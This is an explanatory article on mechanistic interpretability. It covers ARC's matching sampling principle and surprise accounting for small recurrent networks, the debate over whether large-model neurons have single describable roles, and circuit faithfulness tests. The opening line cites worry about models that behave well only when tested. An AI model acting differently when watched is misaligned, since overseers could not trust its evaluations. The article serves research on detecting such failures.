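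This strictness comes from a worry about models that behave well only when they are being tested. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) applies the same rule to every component of a model, so a neuron's behaviour on a hundred inputs does not count as evidence about its behaviour on the rest.

### Two yardsticks

A mechanistic estimate can be very crude. For a model that chooses among ten positions, "10 per cent accurate" is a mechanistic estimate that requires no analysis. The center therefore judges the quality of an estimate in two ways.

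One way to judge a mechanistic estimate of a model's accuracy is to compare its squared error with that of random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. If the model's true accuracy is p, the typical error after N random tests is √(p(1 − p)/N). For a model that is 95.3 per cent accurate, this is about 2.1 percentage points after 100 tests and 0.2 points after 10,000. To match sampling, a mechanistic estimate that uses as much computation as 10,000 tests must typically come within about 0.2 points of the true accuracy.

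The center conjectures that this is always possible, and calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, every network should have an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that lets a mechanistic estimator do at least as well as sampling. In the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the network, the estimator's squared error should be at most ε² times the variance of the network's output. An explanation that simply stated the answer would meet this standard, so the full version requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network. The principle does not require that a person be able to follow the explanation.

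The other measure is surprise accounting, which counts coincidences in bits. A result with a chance of one in 2^k carries k bits of surprise. The total is the surprise in the checks that make up the explanation plus the surprise that remains in the model's accuracy given the explanation. The center counts a model as fully understood if this total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model. If one in a thousand random settings of the weights would do as well, selecting such a setting takes about ten bits.

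The idea is that a full explanation shouldn't have to rely on any coincidences except those that training produces. A list of the model's answers to every input would predict its accuracy perfectly, but it would fail this test because each right answer would add to the surprise.

### Ten parameters: six pieces and 40 bits

The center has spent longest on recurrent networks that look for the second-largest number. A recurrent network reads a list one number at a time and uses the same weights at each step to update its hidden neurons. If h holds the neurons' current values and x is the next number, the update is

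new h = ReLU(Ah + bx)

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last number, the network calculates a score for each position as Ch and chooses the highest.

The smallest network studied has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is the smaller one. It has four weights in A, two in b and four in C.

The center's analysis led to a hand-built version that never makes a mistake. The first neuron adds each new number and the second subtracts it, and each also subtracts its own previous value and adds the other's. If the inputs are 3 and then 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first step and 2 and 0 after the second. The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, and the score for the second position is the second neuron minus the first. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly chooses the first position.

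The trained network's weights have the same signs but less tidy values. Let Δ be the second position's score minus the first's, so that Δ should be positive when x₀ is larger. As long as the same neurons stay above zero, Δ is a fixed combination a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, and both coefficients are positive. Which neurons are above zero depends only on the sign of x₀ and the ratio of the two numbers. When x₀ is positive, there are three cases:

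- If x₁ is well above x₀, only the first neuron is active at the end. Here a₀ is smaller than a₁, so Δ is negative, as it should be.
- If x₁ is well below x₀, only the second neuron is active. Here a₀ is larger than a₁, so Δ is positive, which is also right.
- If the two numbers are close, both neurons are active and the coefficients are almost equal, so Δ is roughly proportional to x₀ − x₁.

Three similar cases cover negative values of x₀, making six pieces in all. The network can make a mistake only in the two pieces where the numbers are close, because a₀ and a₁ differ there by about one part in 2,048. Suppose a₀ is 1.0005 and a₁ is 1. For the inputs 1.0000 and 1.0002, Δ is 0.0003 when it should be negative, so the network chooses the wrong position.

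On a graph of x₀ against x₁, these mistakes fill two thin wedges beside the line x₀ = x₁. Together the wedges cover an angle of 1/2,048 radians out of a full circle of 2π. The inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate should be one in 2π × 2,048, or about one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. This calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

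The surprise in this explanation comes to about 40 bits:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four weights in A is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four pieces | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in the other two pieces, at 11 bits each | 22 |

The predicted error rate is nearly exact, so almost no surprise remains afterwards. The Alignment Research Center considers it plausible that training also supplied about 40 bits, since it probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. But its researchers argued for this figure rather than measuring it, so even here the claim of full understanding depends partly on judgement.

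### Thirty-two parameters: symmetries

Checking the pieces one by one soon becomes impractical, because their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. For a much longer list, the checks would involve far more bits than the weights contain and would take longer than sampling.

The next network has four hidden neurons, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5 per cent accurate. The center's researchers shortened the analysis with approximate symmetries. When two parts of the calculation are nearly mirror images, one check can cover both, which reduces both the computation and the surprise.

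They produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which rely on different symmetries and take different amounts of computation. To check that a good result wasn't luck, they added random noise to the weights and averaged the squared error over many altered networks. The method roughly matched sampling. They think they more or less fully understand the network, though they are less sure than for the first network. They also used the analysis to build by hand a version that is 99.99 per cent accurate.

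### 432 parameters: leave-one-out maxima

The third network has 16 hidden neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is 95.3 per cent accurate. It has far too many pieces to check, so the researchers looked for features instead.

Neurons 2 and 4 depend very little on the others. Neuron 2 holds the largest number seen before the latest one, or zero if all were negative. Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds neuron 2's value, or zero if it doesn't. Their sum is the largest number so far.

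Three more neurons build on these two. Each approximately calculates a maximum minus the latest number. Neuron 7 uses the maximum of the whole list so far, neuron 6 leaves out the second-to-last number, and neuron 1 leaves out the third-to-last. The center calls these "leave-one-out-maximum" features.

For the list 3, 8, 5, 6, the neurons should hold roughly these values:

| Neuron | Calculation | Value |
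|---|---|---|
| 2 | largest of 3, 8, 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 does not exceed 8 | 0 |
| 7 | largest of 3, 8, 5, 6, minus 6 | 2 |
| 6 | largest of 3, 8, 6, minus 6 | 2 |
| 1 | largest of 3, 5, 6, minus 6 | 0 |

Leaving out 5 doesn't change the maximum, but leaving out 8 lowers it to 6. The features therefore give the position of the largest number and the value of the second-largest, but the network still has to compute the second-largest number's position.

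The researchers extended this idea to build a network by hand that calculates all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99 per cent accurate. But it uses 22 hidden neurons, while the trained network has 16, and the researchers couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to their own. The descriptions of the trained network's first five neurons are only approximate, with larger errors for the more complicated neurons, and most of the other 11 have dense connections that are hard to separate.

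The center therefore has no adequate mechanistic estimate of this network's accuracy. It has challenged other researchers to find a method that matches sampling, and says success on most of its larger models would be a major breakthrough.

### What outside solvers added

Two readers worked on the problem in the online comments. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that a simple formula predicted the signals those neurons receive from the others very well (R² = 0.992, where 1 is perfect). The formula uses the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. This reader had not examined most of the other neurons or found how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

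The other reader set every input to zero except the two largest, which raised the network's accuracy to 100 per cent and made its behaviour much easier to see. With these inputs, the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads the list, and how far round it has gone corresponds to a position. A shift about a quarter as large shows whether the largest or the second-largest number comes first. This reader later found that, after a large input, the same neurons tend to switch on and off in a stable sequence. If the sequence is known, several steps of the network can be combined into one linear calculation.

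These are real discoveries about the network, but neither reader used them to estimate its accuracy. That would require deducing the patterns from the weights, and the readers had mostly observed them by running the network. Also, if the network is always right when only two numbers remain, its mistakes on ordinary lists must come from interference by the other eight, which the simplified inputs leave out.

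### Progress on random networks

Most of the center's published progress since then concerns untrained networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) extends the single-neuron calculation given earlier to ordinary layered networks. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the averages, variances and correlations of each layer's neurons from those of the layer before. On wide networks this is more accurate than sampling, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks, or on narrow ones when the estimate has to be very precise.

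In 2026 the center ran a contest to improve on these methods. The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. One entrant, jamesrahenry, describes how sampling with carefully chosen inputs beat formulas alone. One team calculated that even a perfect version of the standard formula method would have come about fifth. In most of the final write-ups, entrants disclosed that AI agents had run much of the experimental work under human direction.

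Trained networks are harder because an estimator has to account for the structure in their weights. The Alignment Research Center plans to watch a network during training and record the structure as it forms. Finding it afterwards may be infeasible, since most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. The researchers have made some progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained, but in June 2026 the center acknowledged that it did not fully understand any non-trivial case of identifying learned structure. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026), a lecture given that August, still described matching sampling on the small trained models as surprisingly difficult.

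### Features without an accuracy figure

Finding the leave-one-out maxima counts as understanding something, in the ordinary sense of the word, about the 432-parameter network. These features have clear meanings, follow from the weights, and helped researchers build a more accurate network.

But they don't explain how well the trained network performs. The hand-built network is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the trained one 4.7 per cent, so someone who used the hand-built network to describe the trained one would expect only about a fifth of the mistakes it actually makes. A list of features can look nearly complete while leaving out whatever causes most of the errors, and researchers would discover the omission if they had to derive the network's accuracy from the list.

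A correct figure doesn't prove understanding either. Someone who always answered "95 per cent" would be nearly right about this network, so the center tests a method on many altered or retrained versions. Even good results on those versions don't prove understanding. In the contest, two teams found by trial and error that multiplying a formula's answers by about 0.992 made them three times better, and jamesrahenry reports that nobody can explain why.

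The center excludes such tricks by requiring estimates to be mechanistic, but it has no formal definition of the word. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) describe trying to find a formal substitute. Sampling's squared error after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of its squared errors over all N is infinite. They conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, enough to make the sum finite. If so, researchers (or AI systems) could search for estimators with that property without defining "mechanistic".

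An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to one version of the conjecture, which the researchers checked with the proof checker Lean. The general version is now very likely false. The property would have been an imperfect substitute anyway, because some sampling methods that spread their inputs evenly also have it. Hilton and colleagues consider the counterexample only slight evidence against the matching sampling principle. The project took about a person-year, and they call it a strategic mistake because they should have foreseen that AI would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem.

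Surprise accounting is better at excluding formulas that fit by chance, since every coincidence counts against the explanation. But it requires an estimate of how many bits of optimisation training supplied, which was uncertain even for a model with ten parameters.

### Is the bar too high?

Few sciences could meet this standard. Pharmacologists can explain how aspirin relieves pain, but they can't deduce from its chemistry what share of patients it will help, so they run trials, which are a form of sampling. Their account of how aspirin works still seems to explain something. The center's definition works better as a standard for a complete explanation than as a test of whether someone understands anything.

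The main practical argument for such a high standard is that rare failures are hard to measure by sampling. Without any mechanistic estimate, 10,000 test runs can show that a small network is 95 per cent accurate, and they take little compute. But suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million. The Alignment Research Center points out that sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to measure the combined chance, which is one in 10¹⁸. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each chance separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

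A partial explanation that identifies the three conditions but not how they are related could make the estimate far too low. If the conditions had a common cause and always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two ways to estimate such probabilities in small transformers: searching for inputs that produce the rare output, and extrapolating from the model's activations. In a later talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton reported that methods using the model's internals beat naive sampling.

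However, squared error is a poor measure for this purpose. Suppose a failure has a one in a billion chance of occurring and testers can do only a million runs. Estimating that chance by sampling gives an expected squared error of about 10⁻¹⁵. Answering "zero" without testing gives a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸, a thousand times smaller, but teaches us nothing about the failure. For rare events, it would make more sense to ask whether an estimate is within, say, a factor of ten of the truth.

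The center expects that a mechanistic method able to match sampling on every network would far outperform it on trained networks, because those have more structure to exploit. The 10-parameter network is a small example of that advantage. A thousand random tests would probably find no mistakes, while examining the weights shows both the error rate and that the errors occur on inputs with two almost equal numbers.

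## Whether the parts of large models have describable roles

The Alignment Research Center's researchers could describe five of the 16 hidden neurons in their 432-parameter network, but they still couldn't deduce how accurate the network was. A large language model can have more than a million neurons. For models of that size, researchers have mostly argued about the more modest question of whether a single neuron does a job that a person could describe. From about 2020, the usual view was that most neurons don't. In October 2026, one of the people who had helped establish that view argued that it was wrong.

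### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The most famous puzzling neuron, in the early image classifier InceptionV1, responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. If superposition is the reason, the pairing is arbitrary (cats could just as well have shared a neuron with teapots), and a researcher can learn nothing from the neuron about how the network recognises cats or cars. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) contrasts such neurons with those of an ideal classifier, each of which would respond to only one visual feature, such as red or a left-facing curve.

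Superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons, though. A network could multiply x and y using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. A neuron that helps to calculate (x + y)² responds to large values of either x or y, so it looks polysemantic even if the network has plenty of neurons to spare.

Two 2023 studies of language models made individual neurons look very hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published on its Transformer Circuits Thread, examined a small one-layer model. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, a model from 2019. Only about 5,200 of these explanations, or 1.7 per cent, captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity, even by the project's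 most generous measure.

Results like these persuaded much of the field to stop interpreting neurons directly. Anthropic's researchers split their model's layer into more features than it had neurons, because they believed the layer held features in superposition. Sparse autoencoders became the standard tool for this, although they have since done poorly in practical use.

### The case that neurons are already clean

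Nick Cammarata worked on the early image circuits and started OpenAI's audit before he joined Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the evidence. He now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats' faces and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of an MIT Technology Review article about the essay.

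He also withdrew the example that had introduced the idea of superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car neuron in InceptionV1 that seemed to pass its signal to a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network stored "car" as a combination of dog neurons, which later layers could read. Cammarata now points out that nothing in the later layers reads that combination. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind.

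His new evidence on image models comes from retraining InceptionV1. He found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original. He then made architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, and kept the model's size and training data the same. In the improved version, he found 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons easy to interpret. The model stayed interpretable in versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, and larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, the smallest versions should have had the most arbitrary mixtures.

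For language models, Cammarata's evidence is less complete. Neurons in most current models can output both positive and negative values, which can mean different things, so he counts each sign (or "pole") separately. From preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

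These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how far down the list of activations the auditor looks. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic, and weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines. An automatic tool also listed unrelated jobs for it. In many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" would come next, which the tool missed because it used only earlier words. Cammarata himself advises readers to treat the overall score as a rough guide.

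### How a neuron comes to mean several things

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows offshoots during training as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily conclude that it had two unrelated roles.

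The weak point in this account is the word "related", because people can find a link between almost any two things. A shared V shape is the kind of link that someone might think of afterwards. Copies of the model saved during training would allow a fairer test. If the neuron grew by small steps, they should show "diy" appearing after "iy" and before "do it yourself". Under superposition, an unrelated meaning could appear without any intermediate step. Training the same model several times from different starting weights would also help, because arbitrary packing should produce different pairings each time.

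Cammarata says the pattern held everywhere he looked, including in the least legible neurons he could find when he trained the original InceptionV1 design again. Checking those neurons is a better test than checking the tidiest ones, but it doesn't show how often the explanation fails.

### Judging neurons by their effects

Early audits mostly examined what activates a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also examines what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the Gospel of John, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". The inputs have no other obvious connection, and an earlier automatic description of them doesn't mention John.

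Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result doesn't rule out neurons that add one concept in recipes and an unrelated one in legal documents, because such neurons would never add both at once. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that the many neurons behind a single fact mostly represent concepts related to that fact.

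Goodfire's own technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), followed. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small groups of neurons called experts and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers traced which earlier parts of the model drive a neuron and which later parts use its output, then grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for instance, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

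AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95 per cent of the time.
- A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token from the description. These predicted values repaired 73 per cent of the damage that removing the neuron had caused, counting only damage that the method could in principle repair.
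- A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens.

The repair test is the most demanding of these, because the description has to replace the neuron while the rest of the model runs. The 95 per cent figure is easier to reach, because a judge with only the vague description "American states" could separate passages about Colorado from random text most of the time. The same judge would do badly at separating them from passages about Utah.

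Good scores are also stronger evidence when random directions in activation space score worse. Any direction has some inputs that activate it most strongly, and an inventive labeller might find a theme in them. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute, but the figures in the list are not measured relative to such a baseline. They are evidence that short descriptions of neurons are useful, but they don't show whether neurons are better units than other directions.

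Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI held talks about buying the company or working with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Results from outside Goodfire are therefore especially useful. Shone and Dunlap did their work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Months before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders, and built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons.

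### How many neurons one token needs

Tigges and colleagues also tested how much the model depends on its less active neurons. For each token, they kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent.

Loss is an average, so the same small rise can result from different kinds of damage. Suppose the loss, measured with natural logarithms, was 2 before the change. A 2.9 per cent rise adds 0.058, which would happen if the model gave every correct token about 6 per cent less probability. It would also happen if 99 tokens in 100 were unaffected and the probability of the remaining one fell by a factor of about 330. A model damaged in the second way could write fluently but fail at tasks that depended on the affected tokens.

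*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether the result holds for other models. It used the same limit of a 2.9 per cent rise and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share kept fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The other three families of dense models, which have no separate experts, showed the same trend less strongly.

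| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The group also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8 per cent leaves out a shared expert that is active for every token, which Tigges and colleagues did not cut. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. A more efficient rule, which ranks all the neurons together, keeps 12 per cent.

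Part of the increase with size may come from how it is measured. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so 2.9 per cent of that loss is a smaller amount, and the models have to stay closer to their original predictions. The rise in Gemma 3 is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

These counts are compatible with the claim that each neuron has one main job, because a model could need 286,000 neurons for a token and have a clear label for every one. The group plans a separate labelling study to test the 90 per cent figure. But the counts affect how useful the labels would be. At ten seconds a label, a person would need 33 days of continuous reading to get through the labels of the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model uses for one token.

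They also complicate Cammarata's account of growth, in which a larger network has many specific car neurons in place of one general one. If growth only made neurons more specific, a given car might need about as many neurons as before. The rising counts suggest that larger models also do more computation on each token, or spread the same computation over more parts.

### Where superposition might remain

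A transformer could have superposition in one part and not in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical well-trained model compresses features in the residual stream but not in its neurons. One of her reasons is that the residual stream needs compression much more. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has about 459,000 neurons, and all of them write to a stream of only 4,096 numbers at each position. Even if every neuron had one clear role, their outputs would have to overlap there.

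She also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. A little interference may be harmless when a model is only storing a feature, but if neurons also calculate with overlapping features, each layer adds errors to those it receives. She thinks correcting these errors would probably take more capacity than it was worth. Her remaining evidence is that a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into separate parts found fewer working parts than neurons in the MLP layers. If the neurons were in superposition, one would expect more parts than neurons.

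Linsefors presents this as her current belief and limits it to models at or near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity does not need to compress anything. If she is right, Cammarata could be right about neurons while the connections between them remained hard to interpret.

A few months earlier, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic had taken a less hopeful view of neurons in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They treat neurons as polysemantic, each contributing to several features depending on the context. They agree with Linsefors that the narrow residual stream forces overlap.

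Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, questions the assumption that features correspond to directions in activation space, which underlies the idea of superposition. He trained a single steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, that steered the model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. If the vector's direction stood for one feature, increasing its strength should have produced more of the same effect. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one.

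Because Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, his results show that common language models can respond to directions in this way, but not how often they do in normal use. The warning also applies to neurons, since each neuron's output is a direction added to the residual stream. A label that fits a neuron at ordinary activations might be wrong when researchers raise its activation far above that range.

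### What the critics dispute

Three well-known researchers responded coolly to the essay, according to *Media Monitor*, which cites the MIT Technology Review article. Christopher Potts called it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly.

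Hilton's figure and Cammarata's measure different things, so they need not conflict. Cammarata counts neurons whose main function a person can name. Hilton's center regards a network as understood when someone can deduce its performance from its weights, and by that standard a model with a good label on every neuron might still be almost entirely unexplained. Neither figure is precise enough to support a strong conclusion.

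Potts's complaint was a fair criticism of the essay's claims about language models, which rested on preliminary audits. It is less fair now, because Tigges and colleagues published their measurements three weeks after the article appeared. But those measurements don't fully answer his complaint, since better labels may not solve the harder problems. Nanda's verdict is consistent with the record, since other researchers had already shown that neurons could support sparse circuits. Cammarata has acknowledged that some readers took his claims too far and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

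### Whether legibility depends on training

The InceptionV1 experiment is important beyond image models because it changed only the architecture and kept the task, the data and the network's size the same. The last layer went from almost entirely illegible to almost entirely legible, so the difficulty of a task doesn't alone determine how legible a network's parts will be. Someone who had examined only the original network might have attributed its illegibility to the complexity of images.

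How interpretable a neuron looks can also depend on how the model sorts its inputs. In mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons look unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them. A neuron that receives only sports reports may seem to specialise in football because it gets no other input. When the group sorted the same tokens in two models with a standard clustering method instead of the router, neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't repeated this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

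Engineers could also train models to be readable. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most of the weights to zero, which leaves each neuron with few connections. A person could list everything that a neuron with ten inputs depends on, but could hardly do so for one with ten thousand. If researchers succeeded in reading such a network, they would know that a readable solution to the task exists, but not whether ordinary training finds one. They therefore couldn't use the result to infer what is inside the models that companies already use.

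The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is more pessimistic. It proposes that ordinary training can produce a network with the right outputs but badly organised internal representations, in which one regularity is split into unconnected pieces and unrelated ones are mixed together. The Othello network's local rules look fractured, because the network learned the same rule for capturing discs separately for different parts of the board.

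Yet each of those rules is easy to describe on its own. A survey of the Othello network's neurons might find a clear role for most of them and rate the network as highly legible, even though the network had never combined the pieces into one rule. Counting legible neurons is a reasonable way to look for entanglement, but it can miss fracture completely.

### From a label to a procedure

A correct label for a neuron may reveal little about the algorithm the network uses, as the Pizza networks that do modular addition show. In a simplified example with numbers modulo 12, one neuron has a preferred direction of 210°, the position of 7. It responds most strongly when both inputs are 7, and less strongly to pairs such as 6 and 8. "Both numbers are near 7" would be a good label, and would probably do well in tests of how well it predicts the neuron's activity. But it wouldn't reveal that the network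 averages two points on a circle and doubles the angle. To see that, someone has to compare the input and output weights of many neurons.

Research on arithmetic in language models ran into the same difficulty. Nikankin and colleagues could label most of the important neurons, but researchers later disagreed about whether the models used an algorithm. The labels were compatible with both answers, since the disagreement was about how the neurons worked together.

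Clear labels on every neuron would still be a great help, because researchers could then try to read the procedure from the connections between neurons. A strong connection from a neuron for French text to one for tax law might suggest that the model uses a document's language to guess its subject. But Turner and colleagues warn that strong connections can exist between parts that never interact on real text. They call these interference weights and regard them as by-products of squeezing many connections through the narrow residual stream. Anthropic's researchers had already found that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens, because the features at the two ends were never active together.

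A diagram of such a model could therefore have an accurate label on every part and still show steps that the model never performs. To remove those steps, researchers have to find out which connections affect the output on real inputs. Turner and colleagues have begun to do this in a single-layer transformer by scoring each connection on how much it changes the output and whether the change helps.

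## Tests that a proposed mechanism must pass

A diagram that labels every part of a network is only a proposal about how the network works. Researchers usually test it by interfering with the network and checking whether its output changes as predicted. Some tests check only whether researchers have found the right parts. Harder tests check whether those parts carry out the stated procedure, or whether the account is good enough to prove how well the network performs.

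### Finding the parts

Many of these tests grew out of work on one task in GPT-2 small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They proposed that it finds the names, discards any that appears twice, and outputs the one that is left. They identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads that carries out this procedure. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before, others steer attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

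They judged the circuit by three criteria:

- **Faithfulness.** The circuit should do the task about as well as the whole model. This rules out circuits that lack something essential.
- **Completeness.** The circuit and the model should still match after a researcher removes the same parts from both. This rules out circuits that leave out spare or parallel parts.
- **Minimality.** Each part should make a difference, at least once certain other parts are gone. This rules out padding.

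A common formula for faithfulness, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, also use, is

F = (C − E) / (M − E)

where C is the circuit's score on the task, M is the full model's score and E is the score with everything ablated. If the circuit scores 0.968, the full model 1.0 and the fully ablated model 0.2, then F = 0.768 / 0.8 = 0.96. Subtracting E is important, because otherwise an empty circuit would look 20 per cent faithful.

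Wang and colleagues used a simpler comparison. The model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" averaged 3.56 over many such sentences. The circuit's average was 0.46 lower, or 87 per cent of the model's.

A proposed mechanism must be tested for completeness as well as faithfulness, because a model might contain two identical circuits, either of which could do the task alone. A researcher who found only one would measure perfect faithfulness but miss half the mechanism. Removing that circuit would expose the mistake, because the model would still do the task.

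Similarly, when Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads from GPT-2, performance fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over their function. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. A simpler circuit without them was at least as faithful, with a gap of only 0.1 from the full model, but removing random sets of heads showed that it was incomplete.

The full circuit did well when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check, so they also searched for the sets whose removal would make the circuit and the model differ most. The worst set produced a difference of 3.09, 87 per cent of the model's original score. The best-known circuit in a language model is therefore faithful on average but fails the strict version of completeness, as its discoverers acknowledge. The circuit also leaves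 out the MLP layers, although the model can't do the task if every MLP layer after the first is removed.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

A faithfulness score depends on what replaces the activations outside the circuit, such as zeros, average activations, or activations from another input. If a different replacement lowered the circuit's score in the example above from 0.968 to 0.7 without changing the other two scores, faithfulness would fall from 0.96 to 0.625.

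The substitute also helps define the task. Averages over similar sentences keep what those sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose the right name. Zeros remove that shared information, so the circuit has to supply it too.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six such choices and found that seven well-known studies each combined them differently. When they retested the GPT-2 circuit by cutting the connections outside it instead of ablating whole heads, its median faithfulness rose well above 100 per cent. A score above 100 per cent means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so something outside the circuit must normally reduce this effect.

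A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model scores 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit scores 3 and 2. Both total 5, so dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 100 per cent. Averaging the percentages for the two sentences, 75 and 200, gives 137.5 per cent. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit they tested matched GPT-2 fairly well on average but badly on many individual sentences, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of per cent.

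They also tested tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs instead of training. One computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, but replacing it with zeros breaks the program. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit thus depends on the kind of ablation, even though the program is known exactly.

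Faithfulness scores can also change with the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used an automatic method to find a circuit for the name task in GPT-2, keeping 5 per cent of the connections. The circuit's score was already poor on sentences with two people, at 0.07, and fell to −0.62 on sentences with three. A faithfulness score means little unless the researchers also state the ablation, the prompts and the averaging method.

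### Parts, activities and organisation

The philosopher of science Carl Craver proposed a two-part test for whether something is a working part of a mechanism. Changing the part should change what the whole does, and changing what the whole does should change the part. The heart counts as part of the system that supplies muscles with oxygen, because stopping it cuts off the supply and running makes it beat faster.

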